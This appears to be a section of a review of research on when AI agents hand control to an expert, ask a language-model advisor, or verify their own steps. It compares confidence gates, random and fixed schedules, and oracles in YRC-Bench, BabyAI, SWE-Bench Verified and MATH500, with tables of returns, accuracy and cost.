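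### Random gates and the oracle in YRC-Bench

Danesh and colleagues tested gates on a larger scale with YRC-Bench, a benchmark of 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent trains on one set of tasks and then faces harder or unfamiliar ones, where it can hand control to an expert at any step. Each step the expert takes subtracts $\alpha$ times the expert's average reward per step from the agent's total reward. When $\alpha$ is 1, an agent that always hands over control earns a total of about zero. The researchers tested each gate at six values of $\alpha$ and combined the results into one score, so a gate could not come out ahead just by doing well at one value.

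The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained gates. Some gates put a threshold on the agent's highest action probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, or the policy entropy. Others used the logits directly or a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

Setting the thresholds was difficult because the expert was not available during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore used a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent in place of the agent, and the fully trained agent in place of the expert. They tried 11 thresholds for each signal and kept the one that performed best with these substitutes.

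No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, so none of maximum probability, the probability gap or entropy stood out as a safe default. A gate that called the expert at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The random gate could make a different number of calls from the other methods, but the score already includes a penalty for calls, so a confidence gate that scores lower than a random one in an environment isn't worth using there.

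Poor rehearsals explain little of this. When the researchers used the real expert and test tasks to choose settings for the best method in each environment, scores barely improved in most cases.

An *oracle* trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the real expert, provides an estimate of how much better a gate could be. duo-ai's *Skyline* explains that human judgment would be a poor standard here because people find it hard to tell when an AI agent needs help. The oracle's training method produced substantially better gates in 10 of the 19 environments.

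How close the gates came to the oracle varied widely by task. In DoorKey, a gate that used the highest logit matched the oracle, and in LavaGap, a gate based on the probability gap came close. The logit-based gates were also statistically tied with the oracle in Climber, a video game. In the robot tasks, no gate came near even the weakest oracle. When the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary gate scored 0.73 and the weakest oracle scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the oracle led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

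The weakest oracle in the packing task is a useful comparison for margin and entropy gates because its only input was the agent's action probabilities. The gates start from the same probabilities but reduce them to one number and apply one threshold, which may lose some useful information. However, the oracle also had the advantage of being trained on the test tasks. Oracles with access to the raw observations did better still in 15 of the 19 environments.

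### How often to ask, and when

The tests of SAGE, in which a learner with high entropy asks a language model for advice, did not include a matched-call comparison. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) provides one for a similar setting. The learner in that paper practices two tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and can ask Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B what to do next.

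Their gate estimates the value of a call directly. It predicts the answers the advisor might give and what the learner would do after each, then compares the expected reward with that of acting alone. It subtracts an allowance for estimation error from the difference and makes the call if the remainder exceeds the price. The learner follows the advised action only if its pessimistic estimate of that action's value is within a set tolerance of its most optimistic estimate for any action.

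The table shows the average return over 20 runs of 60 episodes with the smaller advisor, and the number of calls per run.

| Rule | GoToObj: return | Calls | GoToLocal: return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Value gate, no allowance for error | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
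| Value gate | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, the value gate made almost 98% fewer calls than always asking and improved on never asking by 0.029 (95% interval ±0.016). The larger advisor gave nearly the same result. Always asking was worse than never asking because the advisor's mistakes overrode a policy that was already improving. On GoToLocal, the gate didn't help but still made about 60 calls.

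If Shihab and colleagues had stopped there, the gate would seem to be good at choosing when to ask. They then gave the same number of calls to two simpler rules, one that asked at random and one that used up its calls early in training:

| Task and advisor | Calls | Value gate | Random | Early schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5B | 87 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| GoToObj, 7B | 100 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
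| GoToLocal, 1.5B | 60 | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| GoToLocal, 7B | 55 | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.105 |

The gate beat random calls only in the top row, by 0.019 ± 0.018, and it was never distinguishable from the early schedule. Even the one positive result is doubtful. Shihab and colleagues state that it survives a correction for twenty comparisons, but the interval implies a p-value of about 0.04, and the correction requires one below 0.0025.

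Most of the benefit therefore came from asking fewer than a hundred times instead of 3,400. Some of that benefit is still due to the gate, because the schedule copied its number of calls from the gate. The gate also made fewer calls as the price per call rose. On GoToObj, it made 4.16 calls per episode at a price of zero, 0.56 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. Across five tasks, the untuned gate's return did not differ significantly from that of the best fixed schedule for each task. But the gate did not find the best number of calls for each task, and it could make too many where advice added little, as on GoToLocal. A designer should therefore also test schedules with fewer calls than the gate makes, including none.

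Early advice probably works well here because a few good actions at the start of training lead the learner to rewards, and it needs less help later. In a longer GoToObj run of 500 episodes, the gate's advantage over never asking shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022. An agent that has finished training has no such early learning period, so this result doesn't show that a schedule would match a gate in deployment.

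Choosing when to ask can matter when the value estimates are good. On a simulated combination lock, where Shihab and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each call, the gate closed 47% of the gap between never asking and an oracle's advice. It used 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for always asking. In BabyAI, the estimates were much worse. The allowance for error covered the actual error in 97% of all states, but in only 47% of the states where a call seemed worthwhile, which are the states where the gate uses the estimate.

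### Which steps of a coding task to check

Zou and colleagues found signs that it matters which steps a coding agent checks. In a preliminary experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 worked on the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified. At each checked step, it proposed five actions and then judged which was best. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, labeled the phase of work so that the researchers could restrict checks to one phase.

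| Steps checked | Share of steps | Issues solved | Cost (no checks = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

The agent solved the most issues when it checked only the 4% of steps in which it was finishing the task. On a fixed schedule, it made five times as many checks and solved fewer issues than with no checks. This fits the earlier finding that confidence signals from research agents became useful only near the end of a task.

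The ranking of phases is uncertain. The best and worst rows differ by only eight issues out of 500, each row with checks comes from a single run, and the result without checks varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs. The costs also exclude the model that labeled the phases. The table gives much stronger evidence that checking every step is wasteful, since it more than doubled the cost for a gain of half a percentage point.

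The finished system, SWE-Verifier, replaces the phase labels with a score from a small trained model, Qwen3.5-4B. The system checked 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and raised the share of issues solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions the small model had not trained on, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

Whether selective checking is worth its cost depends on the value of a solved issue. For MiniMax, the gain of 1.73 percentage points justifies the extra 9% in cost if a solved issue is worth more than the cost of about five ordinary attempts. The researchers also had DeepSeek make three complete attempts and pick the best. This solved almost exactly as many issues as SWE-Verifier, but at 4.19 times the cost, and would be worthwhile only if a solved issue were worth the cost of nearly 190 ordinary attempts.

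Zou and colleagues did not compare SWE-Verifier with random checks on 3.4% of steps. Their closest test, on 202 of the issues, changed only the gate and had MiniMax choose between the proposed actions. With the trained gate, the agent checked 5.1% of steps and solved 73.3% of issues. With an untrained gate, it checked 5.4% of steps and solved 71.1% of issues. Results with the same gate varied by about three points between runs, so the 2.2-point difference is weak evidence that training improved the choice of which steps to check.

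Two other details favor SWE-Verifier. The researchers chose its thresholds for MiniMax on issues that also appear in the final test, so the DeepSeek result is fairer. They also leave out the cost of running the small model, although it scores every step.

Extra checks sometimes did harm. The agent solved 68.5% of the 202 issues without checks. With one version of the small model, it solved 72.3% when it checked 0.5% of steps but only 67.2% when it checked them all. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to compare very different actions, while the agent's own proposals often differ only slightly. In another experiment, they told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The share of issues solved fell to about 70% because the request disrupted how the agent explored and repaired the code.

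### Spending the money on the first attempt

Unlike the other studies, Dip and colleagues compare selective checking with giving the model a longer first attempt and never checking. Their gate, SeVRA, decides whether Qwen3-4B should check its answer to a question. The gate is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to predict whether a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The first attempt is normally limited to 4,096 tokens, and the version without checking doubles that limit.

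| Questions and rule | Answers checked | Accuracy | Harmful flips | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, never check | 0% | 59.0% | – | 4,313 |
| MATH500, always check | 100% | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH500, SeVRA | 48.2% | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH500, longer first attempt | 0% | 76.0% | – | 5,124 |
| GSM8K, never check | 0% | 93.4% | – | 1,180 |
| GSM8K, always check | 100% | 93.4% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
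| GSM8K, SeVRA | 3.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K, longer first attempt | 0% | 94.5% | – | 1,157 |

SeVRA reached 76.3% accuracy on MATH500 while checking 48.2% of the answers. Checking the same share at random would give about 67%. SeVRA also kept nearly all the corrections that came from checking every answer.

SeVRA cut harmful flips on MATH500 from 2.2% to 1.0%, but random checks at the same rate would have cut them to about 1.1%. The reduction therefore reflects the smaller number of checks, with no sign that the gate identified which right answers a check would spoil.

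The longer first attempt was as accurate as SeVRA on both sets, within the margin of error, and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. Each additional right answer, compared with a short attempt and no checks, took about 4,800 tokens with the longer attempt and 16,100 with SeVRA. On GSM8K, doubling the limit reduced token use because fewer attempts hit the limit and needed a further call to extract an answer.

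The same cause explains most of SeVRA's success. On MATH500, 45.4% of the short attempts hit the token limit before finishing, and these attempts accounted for 16.9 points of SeVRA's 17.3-point gain. Checking every unfinished attempt and no others would have reached 75.7% without a trained gate. Dip and colleagues also tested a simple statistical gate that used features such as token count and whether the attempt had finished. It reached 75.9% on MATH500 and matched the language-model gates on GSM8K. SeVRA was mostly detecting that the first attempt's token limit was too low, which a designer can fix by raising the limit.

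Better selection could not have added much either. An oracle that made the same number of checks but always chose the most useful ones would have reached 77.7%.

Using more compute on the first answer can also be inefficient. On CommonsenseQA, where always checking did harm, the model answered each question five times and the researchers took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.4%, but each additional correct answer required about 480,000 tokens.

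Dip and colleagues did not test SeVRA on top of the longer first attempt, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors a gate could detect. They recommend adjusting the limit on the first attempt before adding a gate. The gate should then train on attempts made under the new limit, because a gate that has mainly learned to detect unfinished answers will have far fewer of them to detect.
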